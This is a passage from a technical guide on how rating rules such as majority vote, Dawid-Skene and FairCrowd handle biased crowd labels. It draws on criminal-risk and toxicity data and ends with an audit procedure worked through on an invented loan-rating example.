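For each rater, the share of a group's members labelled positive is multiplied by the share labelled negative, and V for the group is the sum of these products over all raters. The formula uses the smaller of the two groups' values. For 21 raters in the 45 percent example, the individual gaps sum to 2.1 and V is 4.78, so the limit is 45 points, while the actual gap is 24. For 101 raters, the limit is 99 points and the actual gap is under 16.

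Singer and colleagues suggest that majority vote is a "bias accumulator rather than a filter" in small crowds, and they offer an algorithm to correct the labels. The limit on the gap isn't enough alone to show that bias accumulates. When all raters have the same bias, the limit rises with the square root of the number of raters, but the gap itself may rise, fall or stay the same below it.

They also ran a simulation in which majority vote increased the gap with fewer than 15 raters. The simulation is weak evidence about shared prejudice, because the simulated raters made mistakes equally often in both directions and half the true labels in each group were positive, so no individual rater favoured either group on average. A gap could arise only by chance or, when the number of raters was even, from ties, which the rule counted as positive.

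The bigger problem in applying these results is that the proof of the upper limit assumes that votes about members of a group are independent. Some people have long criminal records and others have none, so most raters flag the same people even if they never communicate. Suppose every rater flags the same 45 of 100 harmless people in group A and the same 35 of 100 in group B. The gap is then 10 points no matter how many raters vote. In general, a very large crowd flags the people whom more than half of the potential raters would flag, and the gap depends on how many such people are in each group.

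In Dressel and Farid's study, individual raters who weren't told defendants' race had false positive rates that differed by 15.6 points between Black and white defendants. A majority vote of 21 raters would have widened this gap to about 35 points if raters had erred independently and all defendants within each racial group had been equally easy to judge. The actual majority vote of 20 raters narrowed it to 9.9 points, which is still most of the original gap. A developer therefore can't assume that a majority vote will widen a gap or remove it.

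### Why the crowd reached 67 percent and not 87

Individual raters in that experiment were right about 62 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority of 21 would have been right about 87 percent of the time. The real crowd was right only 67 percent of the time, about the same as the 68 percent expected from a majority of three independent raters.

The raters may have misjudged the evidence in the same way, perhaps by giving too much weight to prior convictions. Or they may have judged it reasonably well, but the facts they saw were not enough to predict who would reoffend. Suppose 70 of every 100 people with a certain record commit another crime. Sensible raters will predict reoffending for all 100 and be wrong about the same 30, no matter how many raters are added.

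Statistical models given the same facts can help separate missing information from shared misjudgement. Bansak's two models were right roughly 65 to 71 percent of the time, and the model that Lin and colleagues built for these defendants was right 68 percent of the time. Unlike the raters, the models learned from thousands of known outcomes, yet they did little better than the crowd. Missing information therefore explains most of the shortfall from 87 percent, and shared misjudgement probably accounts for no more than a few percentage points.

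Bansak asks whether reoffending is inherently hard to predict or whether researchers have not collected the right facts. We can't tell from the data which is true, but the difference matters to a developer. If the right facts are missing, collecting them could improve the labels. Adding more raters would not help much in either case.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, found that raters agreed with one another more than their accuracy alone would explain, both in the defendant data and in five other data sets on skin cancer, deepfakes and forecasting. When judging defendants, raters agreed slightly more with a formula based on age and prior crimes than with one another. They may all have been using roughly the same rule as the formula, each applying it somewhat inconsistently. That would explain why they made the same mistakes, but it does not show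 that their rule was wrong.

Shared misjudgement mattered much more when Lin and colleagues asked about violent crime. Raters without feedback predicted it far too often. They also overestimated the risk in the two other sets of records, where 9 and 29 percent of people reoffended. However many raters contributed, the average of their probabilities would still be too high.

A crowd with close to the best available accuracy can still be unfair, because accuracy does not show which mistakes the raters made. Bansak's crowd wrongly flagged 32 percent of people who did not reoffend, compared with 21 to 29 percent for his more complex model, but the crowd also missed fewer of the people who reoffended.

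### What agreement says about accuracy

A developer may treat a 20 to 0 vote as nearly certain and an 11 to 9 vote as doubtful. *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions* (Lee and Lee, 2017) compared nine sets of decisions to test how well the size of a majority indicates whether it is right.

When 40 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions, near-unanimous answers were almost always right. When people judged whether a sound or light lasted longer than a standard, even narrow majorities were usually right. But when fans unanimously predicted which team would win an American football game, they were right only about 70 percent of the time. When nearly all experts agreed on which of two players would score more fantasy-football points, they were right about 60 percent of the time, and when fewer than about 80 percent agreed, they did no better than chance.

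Football experts can know the same statistics and reach the same sensible conclusion, but they can't foresee an injury. Predicting an arrest two years ahead is more like predicting football than diagnosing a lesion that a laboratory can test. Raters who nearly all agree may therefore be expressing a shared judgement about an uncertain event.

### Keeping raters' errors apart

Influence between raters is another source of correlation. Berger and colleagues model this with an "opinion leader", whom the other raters sometimes copy. If all raters are 62 percent accurate, the majority of three independent raters is right 67.7 percent of the time. If two of them each copy the leader half the time, this drops to 63.4 percent. In a very large crowd where each person copies the leader more than about 19 percent of the time, the majority will be wrong whenever the leader is, because fewer than half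 of the others will then be right.

*Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) shows that mistakes everyone sees are more damaging than private misunderstandings. In the experiment, 600 people worked in groups of four to estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Each person saw an accurate thermometer, but the researchers said it might be inaccurate. From the second round, participants also saw their teammates' previous estimates.

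In some groups, the researchers altered each estimate separately for every teammate who saw it. In others, they altered it once, so that all the teammates saw the same wrong number. Each alteration was at most five units on a scale from 50 to 250. Groups that saw the same altered numbers spent more rounds clustered tightly around a wrong answer. Their members received errors that were more alike, but they did not follow one another more closely than people in the other groups did.

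Averaging more independent errors lowers the variance of the average, which helps to explain this. A group of four has 12 separate alterations per round if each teammate sees a different one, but only four if everyone sees the same ones. The variance of the average alteration is therefore three times as large in the second case.

Developers can avoid much of this by hiding other raters' answers and the running vote. They also need to check the page that all the raters read. If one rater misreads "one prior conviction" as "ten", the others can correct the mistake, but if the page wrongly says ten, even independent raters will all make the same error. A misleading charge description or an unrepresentative photograph could have the same effect, and adding raters would not correct it.

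### What a varied panel can do

A developer might try to improve the crowd by selecting its most accurate members. In Bansak's analysis, individual accuracy ranged from 38 to 80 percent, but each person judged only 50 defendants. If 400 people all had a true accuracy of 62 percent, luck alone would produce scores from roughly 40 to just over 80 percent. Some raters may well be better than others, but a high score on 50 cases is poor evidence of it, so the developer would need to test the high scorers again on new cases.

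Another option is to choose raters whose errors differ. A crowd's bias is the average of its subgroups' biases, weighted by subgroup size. In an invented example, white raters score Black defendants three points too high and Black raters score them three points too low. A panel split evenly between the two groups has no bias on average, but one that is 72 percent white and 28 percent Black scores those defendants about 1.3 points too high. Adding more raters in the same proportions does not reduce this bias, but changing the proportions can remove it.

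There is some evidence of such cancellation. Biswas and colleagues found that Black and white raters each slightly favoured defendants of their own race, and Peng and colleagues found that men and women had opposite preferences for some jobs. The mix of raters mattered in both cases. A varied panel can also reduce the correlation r if its members notice different things. Halving r from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the limit on the effective number of raters from 10 to 20.

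But people from different backgrounds do not necessarily make different mistakes. In Mallari and colleagues' paired-profile test, showing a person as Black instead of white lowered predictions of reoffending by 0.5 points among male raters and 1.3 among female raters, so changing the balance of men and women could only move the overall effect between those values, not reverse it. Similarly, if every group of raters scores certain people at least three points too high, no mixture of those groups will have an average bias below three points.

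A varied panel also can't add information that nobody has. All its members see the same short description, and they may all rely on prior convictions because little else on the page helps them predict reoffending. By Aksu's theorem about shared causes of error, a large crowd's vote can overcome a misleading clue if most people still answer correctly despite it, so using different raters helps only if enough of them are not misled. If the clue makes most people answer wrongly in 10 percent of cases, the majority will be wrong in about 10 percent of cases, however large the crowd.

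### Surprisingly popular answers

Sometimes a minority knows the right answer and why most people will get it wrong. Majority vote discards that knowledge. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a way to recover it: ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then select the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

For example, many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose that, when asked whether it is, 65 percent say yes, but on average people predict that 75 percent will. "No" then gets 35 percent of the votes against a predicted 25 percent, so it is surprisingly popular and wins. This is the correct answer, because the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this can foresee that many others will say yes, and their predictions help raise the predicted share of "yes" above its actual share.

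The method could help with some crowd labels. Suppose 60 of 100 raters call a man high risk because one of his convictions sounds violent. The other 40 call him low risk because they know that the law uses the same term for minor incidents. The 60 expect 75 percent of raters to say "high risk", and the 40 expect 85 percent to say it. The average prediction is 79 percent, but only 60 percent say "high risk", so the method selects "low risk".

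Suppose 95 of 100 raters call a man high risk because they hold a stereotype about his group, and they expect 90 percent of people to agree. The five who reject the stereotype know how common it is and expect 95 percent to say "high risk". The average prediction is just over 90 percent, but the actual share is 95, so "high risk" is surprisingly popular and the method confirms the stereotype. The method works when enough knowledgeable people reject the common answer to make it less popular than the crowd expects, and here too few do.

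The method helps little in predicting arrests when nobody has the missing facts. For moral questions, a surprisingly popular answer may reveal an opinion that is more common than people expect, but that does not make the opinion right. If nearly everyone shares a stereotype, the developer needs evidence that does not depend on raters' beliefs about one another, such as reliable outcome data or a paired-profile test.

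## Combining the ratings: what each rule does to a biased crowd

Majority vote counts every rater equally, including people who click at random to get paid. Statisticians have developed rules that give better raters more weight. Since the developer usually doesn't know the right answers, the weights have to come from comparing raters with one another. This works when raters make different mistakes, but when most of them share a bias, the biased raters agree with one another most often and can end up with the most weight.

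### Grading raters without an answer key

Majority vote needs only a count and a way to settle ties. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) reports that in medical imaging a senior specialist often settles them, or someone tosses a coin.

In *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, Zheng, Li and colleagues give a small example in which weighting raters works better than counting votes. Three people judge which of six pairs of product listings describe the same product. Two pairs match, but majority vote misses one and ties on the other. On the five pairs without a tie, one rater sided with the majority four times and the other two three times each. Giving more weight to the rater who sided with the majority most often makes all six labels correct.

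The best-known rule of this kind comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates for patient records when nobody knows the true answers. For a yes-or-no question such as "Is this person high risk?", a program can apply the method, now known as Dawid-Skene, in four steps:

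1. Give each person a starting probability of being high risk, equal to the share of raters who said so.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and estimate how often each rater misses high-risk people and how often each flags harmless ones.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate each person's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, then label everyone above one half "high risk".

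The recalculation in step 3 is:

probability of high risk = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the estimated share of high-risk people among all the cases, a is the chance of getting exactly these answers if the person is high risk, and b is the chance of getting them if the person is not. The program finds a and b by multiplying together each rater's chance of giving the answer they gave. The result is a weighted vote. A rater who is right 80 percent of the time about both kinds of people counts 3.4 times as much as one who is right 60 percent of the time, and a rater who is right half the time has no effect.

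Raykar and colleagues designed Learning from Crowds for radiologists' readings of scans. It adds a model that predicts the label from the facts of the case, such as the shape of a lesion or the number of prior convictions. The model's prediction replaces p, so each case has its own starting estimate, and the program retrains the model in every round. Without the facts of the case, the method is nearly the same as Dawid-Skene.

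In a simulation with one expert and seven novices reading mammograms, the method from Learning from Crowds ranked a random cancer above a random harmless lesion 97 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for majority vote. But the researchers programmed the readers to make independent mistakes. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the figures were 94.4 and 93.7 percent. Zheng and colleagues tested 17 rules on five data sets and found none that was consistently best.

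### How a shared bias earns a better grade

In an invented example, five raters label 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, and half of each group is truly high risk. Two raters label everyone correctly. The other three wrongly flag the same 20 low-risk people in group A, because a detail in those people's descriptions fits a stereotype, but label everyone else correctly. Majority vote flags those 20 people by three votes to two.

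Dawid-Skene starts by giving them a 60 percent probability of being high risk. After one round of recalculation it is 95 percent, and after two it is above 99.99 percent. The raters' grades are by then almost the reverse of the truth:

| | Three biased raters | Two careful raters |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really correct | 90% | 100% |
| Harmless people they really flag | 20% | 0% |
| Harmless people they flag, as estimated | 0% | 0% |
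| High-risk people they miss, as estimated | 0% | 17% |

This happens because the calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Under that assumption, three raters would be extremely unlikely to flag the same 20 harmless people, so the calculation rates the other explanation as more probable, that the 20 are high risk and the careful raters missed them.

The final labels for these 200 people are the same as under majority vote, but the probabilities no longer show any disagreement. Dawid-Skene can also label a new person less accurately than majority vote does. Suppose only three raters judge a harmless newcomer, and one biased rater flags him while both careful raters clear him. Majority vote correctly clears him, but Dawid-Skene labels him high risk using the raters' grades it has already calculated.

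Learning from Crowds can spread the error further. If the model's inputs include the misleading detail, the model learns to treat that detail as a sign of high risk. It then raises the starting estimate for everyone with that detail, including people most raters cleared.

Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are not entirely true. Their method treats a rater as equally accurate on every kind of case, although some radiologists are better at spotting certain lesions. It also treats raters' decisions as independent, although nearly all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer. A rater who is harsh only towards group A violates the first assumption, and a crowd that shares a stereotype violates both. Estimating error rates separately for each group would not correct the invented crowd's labels, because the majority would still be wrong about the same 20 people.

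### Three rules on the Broward County defendants

Lazier and colleagues applied all three rules to the answers Dressel and Farid had collected on 1,000 defendants and compared the resulting labels with the recorded outcomes.

| Rule | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Gap in error rates (equalized odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.8% | 16.6 points | 12.0 points |
| Dawid-Skene | 66.3% | 18.3 points | 13.6 points |
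| Learning from Crowds | 66.4% | 18.4 points | 14.2 points |

The two elaborate rules labelled only five or six more defendants correctly and slightly widened both gaps. Lazier and colleagues do not report whether differences this small could be due to chance. But they found the same pattern in online comments that raters had judged for toxicity. On those comments, accuracy rose from 92 percent with majority vote to 95 percent with Learning from Crowds, and the parity gap rose from 60.7 to 64 points.

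They also graded individual raters and found that some were both accurate and, by their measures, unfair. The average parity gap was 46 points among raters who were 60 to 70 percent accurate about defendants, and still 36 points among those who were 80 to 90 percent accurate. A rule that rewards accuracy will therefore keep many raters with large gaps.

Removing the raters they classed as unfair did not work well either. Accuracy fell because many of those raters were accurate, and some defendants were left with no raters. The experiment's design may have contributed, because if the Black defendants in one set of 50 happened to have much longer records, all 20 raters of that set could look unfair.

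Many of the individual gaps are also partly due to chance. A rater who judges 25 Black and 25 white defendants, and is equally likely to flag any of them, will show a gap of more than 10 points nearly half the time and more than 20 points about one time in eight. The averages use the size of each gap and ignore its direction, so raters who lean in opposite directions do not cancel out as they do in a vote.

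### Does a 17-point gap show bias?

More basically, the parity gap is a poor test of these raters because the recorded base rates in this sample differ by 20 points, at about 57 percent for Black defendants and 37 percent for white ones. A perfect rater would have the same gap and would count as unfair under a 10-point limit, while a rater who tossed a coin would have no gap on average and would pass.

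The crowd's gap was no larger than the gap in the records. Lazier and colleagues also report the ratio between the shares flagged in the two groups, which implies that majority vote flagged about 56 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, and Dawid-Skene about 55 and 37 percent. The wider gap under Dawid-Skene may therefore mean only that its labels were closer to the records.

The comparison has to use base rates for the people the crowd labelled. In the full Broward County file, the base rates differ by only 12 points, so using that figure would make the crowd seem to have exaggerated the difference.

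A gap smaller than the one in the records does not clear the crowd, though, because its predictions were often wrong. If its error rates had been the same for both groups, the expected gap would have been:

parity gap = difference in base rates × (share of reoffenders flagged − share of non-reoffenders flagged)

Averaged across the two groups, Dressel and Farid's figures show that the crowd flagged about 65 percent of reoffenders and 32 percent of non-reoffenders, a difference of 33 points. Multiplying the 20-point difference in base rates by 0.33 gives a gap of about 7 points between the groups' flag rates. The other 10 points of the gap came from the crowd's unequal error rates.

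A developer with recorded outcomes learns more from the error rates than from the parity gap, because error rates show who receives the wrong labels. In the toxicity data, the parity gap under majority vote was 61 points but the gap in error rates was only 1.6, so the crowd mostly reproduced a difference already present in the reference labels. People also made the reference labels, so those labels could contain the same bias.

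Unequal error rates can still come from prior convictions or uneven policing rather than prejudice, so the developer also needs a paired-profile test. Without recorded outcomes, a parity gap is only a reason to investigate further. Singer and colleagues prove that a rater who treats otherwise identical cases the same way can still have a parity gap if the facts of the cases differ between groups.

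### Forcing the groups' shares together

Several methods are nevertheless designed to close the parity gap, partly because a developer can measure it without outcomes. *Towards Fair Truth Discovery from Biased Crowdsourced Answers* (Li, Sun and Wang, 2020) sets a limit on the gap and proposes three ways to meet it. One, Pre-TD, removes bias from the raters' answers before combining them. Another, Post-TD, combines the answers first and then changes the resulting labels.

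FairTD corrects for bias while combining the answers. As Singer and colleagues describe it, FairTD treats each answer as the sum of the truth, the rater's bias towards the relevant group and a random error. It corrects the answers of raters who violate parity, gives more weight to steadier raters, and repeats the process until the gap between groups is within the limit. Li and colleagues found it the most accurate of their three methods. In some settings it was also more accurate than combining the answers without a fairness limit, because it removed some poor answers.

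Singer and colleagues object that FairTD has no proof that its calculation will settle, and that it models yes-or-no answers as if they were measurements on a continuous scale. Their alternative, FairCrowd, works on the output of any combining rule that gives each person a probability. Instead of labelling everyone above 50 percent "high risk", it uses a different threshold for each group:

threshold = 50% ± β / (2 × the group's share of all cases)

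The program adds the second term for one group and subtracts it for the other, and it searches for the value of β that meets the limit with the fewest expected mistakes. If the groups are the same size and β is 0.1, the thresholds are 60 percent for Black defendants and 40 percent for white defendants. With vote shares as the probabilities, the program would label a Black defendant with 11 of 20 votes low risk and a white defendant with 9 high risk. People exactly on a threshold may get a random label, with the odds set to meet the limit.

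FairCrowd did better than Post-TD on simulated data, the defendants and the toxic comments, especially under strict limits. This is probably because Post-TD uses only the final labels, which don't show whether a vote was 11 to 9 or unanimous, whereas FairCrowd changes the closest calls. The two methods performed more similarly on social media posts rated for hate speech. FairCrowd applied to a plain majority vote did at least as well as FairTD wherever the researchers could compare them. On the two larger data sets, FairTD had not finished after 30 hours, while FairCrowd took less than two seconds.

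Singer and colleagues scored the labels with F1, which combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives that are labelled positive. Stricter limits usually lowered F1, but for majority vote on the defendants it stayed about the same at every limit.

That score can stay stable even when the mistakes shift from one group to the other. Suppose the program flags 48 percent of each group, and the crowd still flags reoffenders 33 points more often than non-reoffenders. The false positive rate in each group is 48 minus 33 times the group's base rate of reoffending. This is about 29 percent for Black defendants and 36 percent for white defendants, so the crowd's original 10-point gap against Black defendants becomes a 7-point gap against white defendants. Flagging Black defendants about 7 points more often than white defendants would make the error rates roughly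 equal. But if uneven policing created the difference in base rates, equal flag rates could be closer to the truth than the records are.

### Sending cases to raters who balance each other

Goel and Faltings try to equalise error rates before the labels exist by choosing who rates what. The developer first gives every rater some gold tasks, cases with known outcomes, that cover both outcomes in both groups. A program then sets how often each rater is sent a new case. It maximises expected accuracy while keeping the average cost within budget and the difference in error rates within a limit. It also caps each rater's share of the work, at 1 percent in their tests.

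Like a varied panel, the method relies on raters who lean in opposite directions. Suppose one rater wrongly flags 40 percent of harmless people in group A and 30 percent in group B, and another wrongly flags 25 percent in A and 35 percent in B. Sending half the cases to each rater gives a false positive rate of 32.5 percent in both groups. If every rater leans the same way, the developer has to relax the limit. The program doesn't need to know which group each new case belongs to, which helps where law or ethics rules out using that information.

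Goel and Faltings tested this on simulated answers about 6,150 defendants, using error rates they estimated for each of Dressel and Farid's 400 raters. As they added gold tasks, the difference in error rates approached their 1-point limit, and accuracy was about as high as with a method that optimized only for accuracy. When more accurate raters tended to charge more, their method was both more accurate and fairer.

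The simulation probably overstates how well the method works. Each real rater had judged only 50 people, or about a dozen for each combination of group and outcome, so some would have seemed to lean the opposite way from the rest by chance. The simulation treated those chance leanings as permanent traits, which gave the program more opposing raters to mix than a real crowd might contain.

Gold tasks are also expensive. With 400 raters and 20 gold tasks of each of the four types, the developer would pay for 32,000 answers before labelling a single new case, compared with 20,000 in Dressel and Farid's whole experiment with race hidden. Goel and Faltings prove a limit on how far the real difference in error rates can exceed the target. By their formula, the developer would need about 2,070 gold tasks of each type per rater to be 95 percent sure that the excess is below 10 points. Far fewer were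 enough in the simulation, but a developer who used so few could not rely on the proof.

### Keeping the disagreement or choosing who decides

All these rules produce one label per person, but the developer could keep the spread of answers instead. If 13 of 20 raters call a man high risk, his label becomes 0.65. Raykar and colleagues point out that this amounts to treating each rater's answer as a separate training example. For software that accepts only yes or no, they suggest copying the case, so that a label of 0.8 becomes eight copies marked "yes" and two marked "no".

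Keeping the vote shares does not remove a shared bias, but it preserves the minority's answers, which matters most for moral questions. Dawid-Skene assumes that every question has one true answer, so if a minority thinks a bail rule is unfair, the method treats that view as an error. Its probabilities cannot replace the vote shares either. Singer and colleagues found that these probabilities often cluster so close to 0 or 1 that FairCrowd could not find a useful threshold without first spreading them out.

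A vote share is not the probability that someone will reoffend, as Bansak's analysis showed. The same vote share can also correspond to different reoffending rates in different groups. Chouldechova calls a score test-fair if people with the same score reoffend equally often regardless of group, and COMPAS scores came close to this. A developer with outcome records can check vote shares the same way, for example by comparing the reoffending rates of Black and white defendants who each received about 14 of 20 votes.

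If a single label is needed, the developer can decide openly whose judgement should count. Suppose 9 of 14 white raters and 2 of 6 Black raters call a man high risk. The simple vote is 11 to 9 for "high risk". If the developer gives the two groups equal weight, support falls to 49 percent and the label changes. Neither result is more neutral, because the simple vote gives most of the influence to whichever group signed up in larger numbers.

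Raykar and colleagues offer a milder version, in which the developer sets the program's starting estimate of how reliable particular raters are. The crowd's answers can still override that estimate, and in the invented crowd of five they would lower it for the two careful raters. A fixed panel avoids this, but its labels are only as good as the developer's reasons for choosing its members.

| Method | What the developer needs | What it treats as correct or fair |
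|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The answers | The view of more than half the raters |
| Dawid-Skene | Enough answers to compare raters | The view of raters who agree consistently |
| Learning from Crowds | The same, plus the facts of each case | That view, adjusted to fit patterns in the facts |
| Pre-TD, FairTD and Post-TD | Each person's group | Similar shares of positive labels in each group |
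| FairCrowd | Each person's group and a probability | Similar shares of positive labels in each group |
| Goel and Faltings | Gold tasks with outcomes from both groups | Equal error rates, judged by the records |
| Vote shares | The answers | Every rater's opinion, including the minority's |
| Chosen panel | Who the raters are | The view of the people the developer selected |

A developer who stores only the final labels can't switch to another rule later. Saving each rater's answers takes very little storage and lets the developer run several rules on the same cases to see whose labels change.

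## Auditing the labels before any model is trained

A developer who has saved every rater's answers can check them for bias before training a model. The audit has eight steps. After some results, the developer should stop the project until someone has explained or fixed the problem.

| Step | What to record | What should stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State what the label measures | Question, page, outcome, raters, pay, dates | Nobody can say what would make a label wrong |
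| 2. Run a paired-profile test | Each rater's answers to both versions | A direct effect of group clearly above 2 points |
| 3. Compare error rates, where outcomes exist | Labels and outcomes for each group | A gap above 5 points that chance can't easily explain |
| 4. Compare similar people, where no outcomes exist | Labels, sorted by the relevant facts | The same |
| 5. Measure agreement | Disagreement within and across groups of raters | Agreement near chance, or labels that depend on which group rated |
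| 6. Change the page and repeat | Labels from each version | An irrelevant detail that changes the labels |
| 7. Ask a separate panel | The panel's answers and reasons | A serious objection that nobody can answer |
| 8. Decide | The decision, the reasons and who made it | Any failed check that nobody has fixed |

The limits of 2 and 5 points are examples, and a developer may have reasons to choose others. Draws, Rieger and colleagues, in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, advise setting such limits before collecting any data. A developer who sets them after seeing the results can always choose limits that the labels pass.

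### An invented set of loan ratings

A lender wants a model to screen loan applications. The lender has 2,000 old applications, half from a minority group, A, and half from group B. It granted 1,200 of the loans and knows which borrowers defaulted, meaning they missed three monthly payments in a row within two years. For each application, five raters see the applicant's first name, age, income, debts, missed payments on earlier loans, neighbourhood and reason for borrowing, and predict whether the applicant will default. A majority vote labels the application "risky" or "safe".

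| Applicants | A, risky | A, safe | B, risky | B, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got a loan and repaid | 120 | 280 | 119 | 476 |
| Got a loan and defaulted | 65 | 35 | 63 | 42 |
| No loan, no missed payments | 20 | 80 | 18 | 102 |
| No loan, one missed payment | 60 | 90 | 35 | 65 |
| No loan, two or more missed payments | 175 | 75 | 52 | 28 |
| Total | 440 | 560 | 287 | 713 |

The crowd labelled 44 percent of applicants in group A as risky, and 29 percent in group B. That 15-point gap could come from differences in the applicants' finances, the raters' beliefs about the groups, or both.

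### Step 1: state what the label measures and who rated

The lender first defines "risky" in a sentence that evidence could contradict. Here it means that most raters expect this applicant to miss three payments in a row within two years. The label doesn't cover whether the applicant is trustworthy or deserves a loan. If the team can't agree on such a definition, the raters probably answered different questions.

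The lender then saves the page exactly as raters saw it, along with the pay, the dates and any screening test. For every answer, it keeps the rater's code, the time and the answer's position in the sequence, because later steps need all three. Two hundred raters judged 50 applications each; 150 said they belonged to group B and 50 to group A.

Several templates help with this record. Fabris and colleagues describe Datasheets for Datasets, which has more than 50 questions about why and how a data set was made, and Dataset Nutrition Labels, which add statistics such as how the variables relate. Data statements are a similar template for language data and cover who the speakers were. Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues (2021) offer a checklist for crowdsourcing in *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments and a Checklist*.

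Documentation helps only if people read it. Many fairness studies have used German Credit, a standard data set of loan applicants, to compare men and women. Fabris and colleagues point out that the existing documentation showed that nobody can reliably recover the applicants' sex from the data.

These templates mostly leave out the raters' habits of thought, which is the gap that Draws and colleagues try to fill. They adapted a list of 12 questions that business managers use to check their decisions. Applied to the loan page, the questions look like this:

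| Bias | What the lender asks |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | Does the pay or bonus favour one answer, or rushing? |
| Affect heuristic | Could liking an applicant change the answer? |
| Groupthink | Can raters see how others answered? |
| Salience | Does one fact stand out, such as a debt in bold type? |
| Confirmation | Will raters look for facts that fit what they already believe? |
| Availability | Could a name or neighbourhood bring a stereotype to mind? |
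| Anchoring | Could the first applicant, or the first line, set the standard for the rest? |
| Halo effect | Could an irrelevant detail affect the whole judgement? |
| Sunk cost | Do raters know at the start that there are 50 applications? |
| Overconfidence | Could raters overestimate how well they understand debt? |
| Disaster neglect | Do raters know what happens if they do the job badly? |
| Loss aversion | Could raters fear that they won't get paid, and leave? |

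The checklist works best before collection, when the lender can still change the page. It identifies possible biases, which the lender then has to test for. Three of the researchers applied it to 27 papers from a crowdsourcing conference and judged that salience bias was possible in 93 percent of them and anchoring in 81 percent. Only eight papers discussed any such bias. The researchers marked a bias as possible whenever they could not rule it out from the task description, so these percentages do not show how often raters were actually biased.

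### Step 2: run a paired-profile test

The lender takes 200 applications and makes two versions of each, identical except that one gives the applicant a name common in group A and the other a name common in group B.

The test has to be large, because the effect may be small. For two versions with independent answers, the number needed is:

answers per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the share of "risky" answers and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of size d, at 80 percent. When p is near 50 percent, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9,800 answers per version, and a 1-point difference takes four times as many.

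Answers from one rater are not independent, since some people are harsher than others. If each rater gives 50 answers and the correlation between any two answers from the same rater is 0.05, the lender needs 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, times as many answers as it would if they were independent. That makes about 34,000 answers per version, from about 1,350 raters in all.

Pairing removes most of this cost. If each rater sees 25 applications with group A names and 25 with group B names, a harsh rater is harsh to both groups, and the harshness cancels out in the comparison. The multiplier falls from 3.45 to 1 − 0.05, or 0.95, so the lender needs only about 9,300 answers per version, from about 370 raters. At five cents an answer, the bill falls from about $3,400 to about $930. This assumes all raters react to the names in much the same way. If some favour group A and others group B, the lender needs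 more raters.

The audit needs still fewer answers if the same rater sees both versions of an application, as Mallari and colleagues did with defendants. If raters repeat their answer 75 percent of the time, about 4,900 answers per version are enough. But a rater who reads the same finances twice under different names is likely to guess the purpose of the test.

The lender avoids repeats and collects 20,000 answers from 400 new raters, twice as many answers as it collected for the labels. Draws and colleagues note that a statistical test may require combining each rater's answers first. For each rater, the lender therefore takes the share of applications called risky under group A names and subtracts the share called risky under group B names. It then averages the 400 differences. Raters call 42 percent of applications risky under group A names and 38 percent under group B names, a difference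 of 4 points. The margin of error is about 1.3 points, so the direct effect is probably between 2.7 and 5.3 points. That is above the limit, so the project stops until the lender has dealt with the effect.

The labels would not automatically have passed if the difference had been smaller. Draws and colleagues warn that a non-significant result does not show that bias is absent, and they recommend adding Bayesian tests, which can measure support for "no difference". A simpler rule is to pass the labels only if the whole range lies within 2 points of zero. Even if names had no effect, the labels would pass this rule only about two times in three, so the lender should be ready to pay for more answers.

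Averages can also hide opposite effects. In this test the whole difference comes from men's names, which raters called risky 46 percent of the time in group A and 38 percent in group B. For women's names the figure was 38 percent in both groups. If raters had also been 8 points more lenient to women in group A, the two effects would have cancelled and the labels would have passed the test. Checking men and women separately with the same precision takes twice as many answers, and comparing the two effects that precisely takes four times as many. The lender therefore has to choose a few important subgroups in advance.

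Raters who guess the study's purpose can also hide an effect. Suppose three in four raters call group A risky 4 percentage points more often, but the rest suspect a test of prejudice and call it risky 4 points less often. The lender would measure a gap of only 2 points. It can ask raters afterwards what they thought the study was about and compare their first few answers, given before a pattern was visible, with the rest. Using separate raters who each see names from only one group would give them less to guess from, but the lender would lose the savings from pairing.

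A name can suggest someone's class or age as well as their group, so the lender should use many names and check beforehand what people infer from them.

### Step 3: compare error rates where outcomes exist

Among borrowers who repaid, the crowd labelled 120 of 400 in group A risky and 119 of 595 in group B, which gives false positive rates of 30 and 20 percent. The margin of error on this 10-point gap is about 5.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, and the labels fail this check too. The false negative rates are 35 and 40 percent, but so few people defaulted that the margin of error on that 5-point gap is 13 points.

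It helps to calculate the direction of the errors as well as their number. Draws, La Barbera and colleagues did this in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* for 200 American raters who judged whether politicians' statements were true. They averaged each rater's absolute error and also the signed error, in which overrating and underrating cancel. Compared with professional fact-checkers, raters leaned towards "true" by 0.32 points on a three-level scale from −1 to 1. In the loan data, the crowd was too pessimistic about both groups. It called 37 percent of group A borrowers risky when 20 percent defaulted, a gap of 17 percentage points, and 26 percent of group B when 15 percent did, a gap of 11.

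A lower error rate doesn't always mean better judgement. In the fact-checking data, raters tended slightly to overrate statements that suited their own politics. They also overrated statements in general, so the average rater judged other parties' statements more accurately than their own party's. This result was exploratory, but the same thing could happen with loans if raters distrust all borrowers and favour one group.

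The gap in false positive rates does not prove prejudice either. In each group, a "risky" label was correct for 35 percent of the borrowers who received it. Chouldechova's formula shows that when this percentage is the same across groups, their error rates can differ simply because their default rates do. The evidence that names influenced the labels comes from the paired-profile test.

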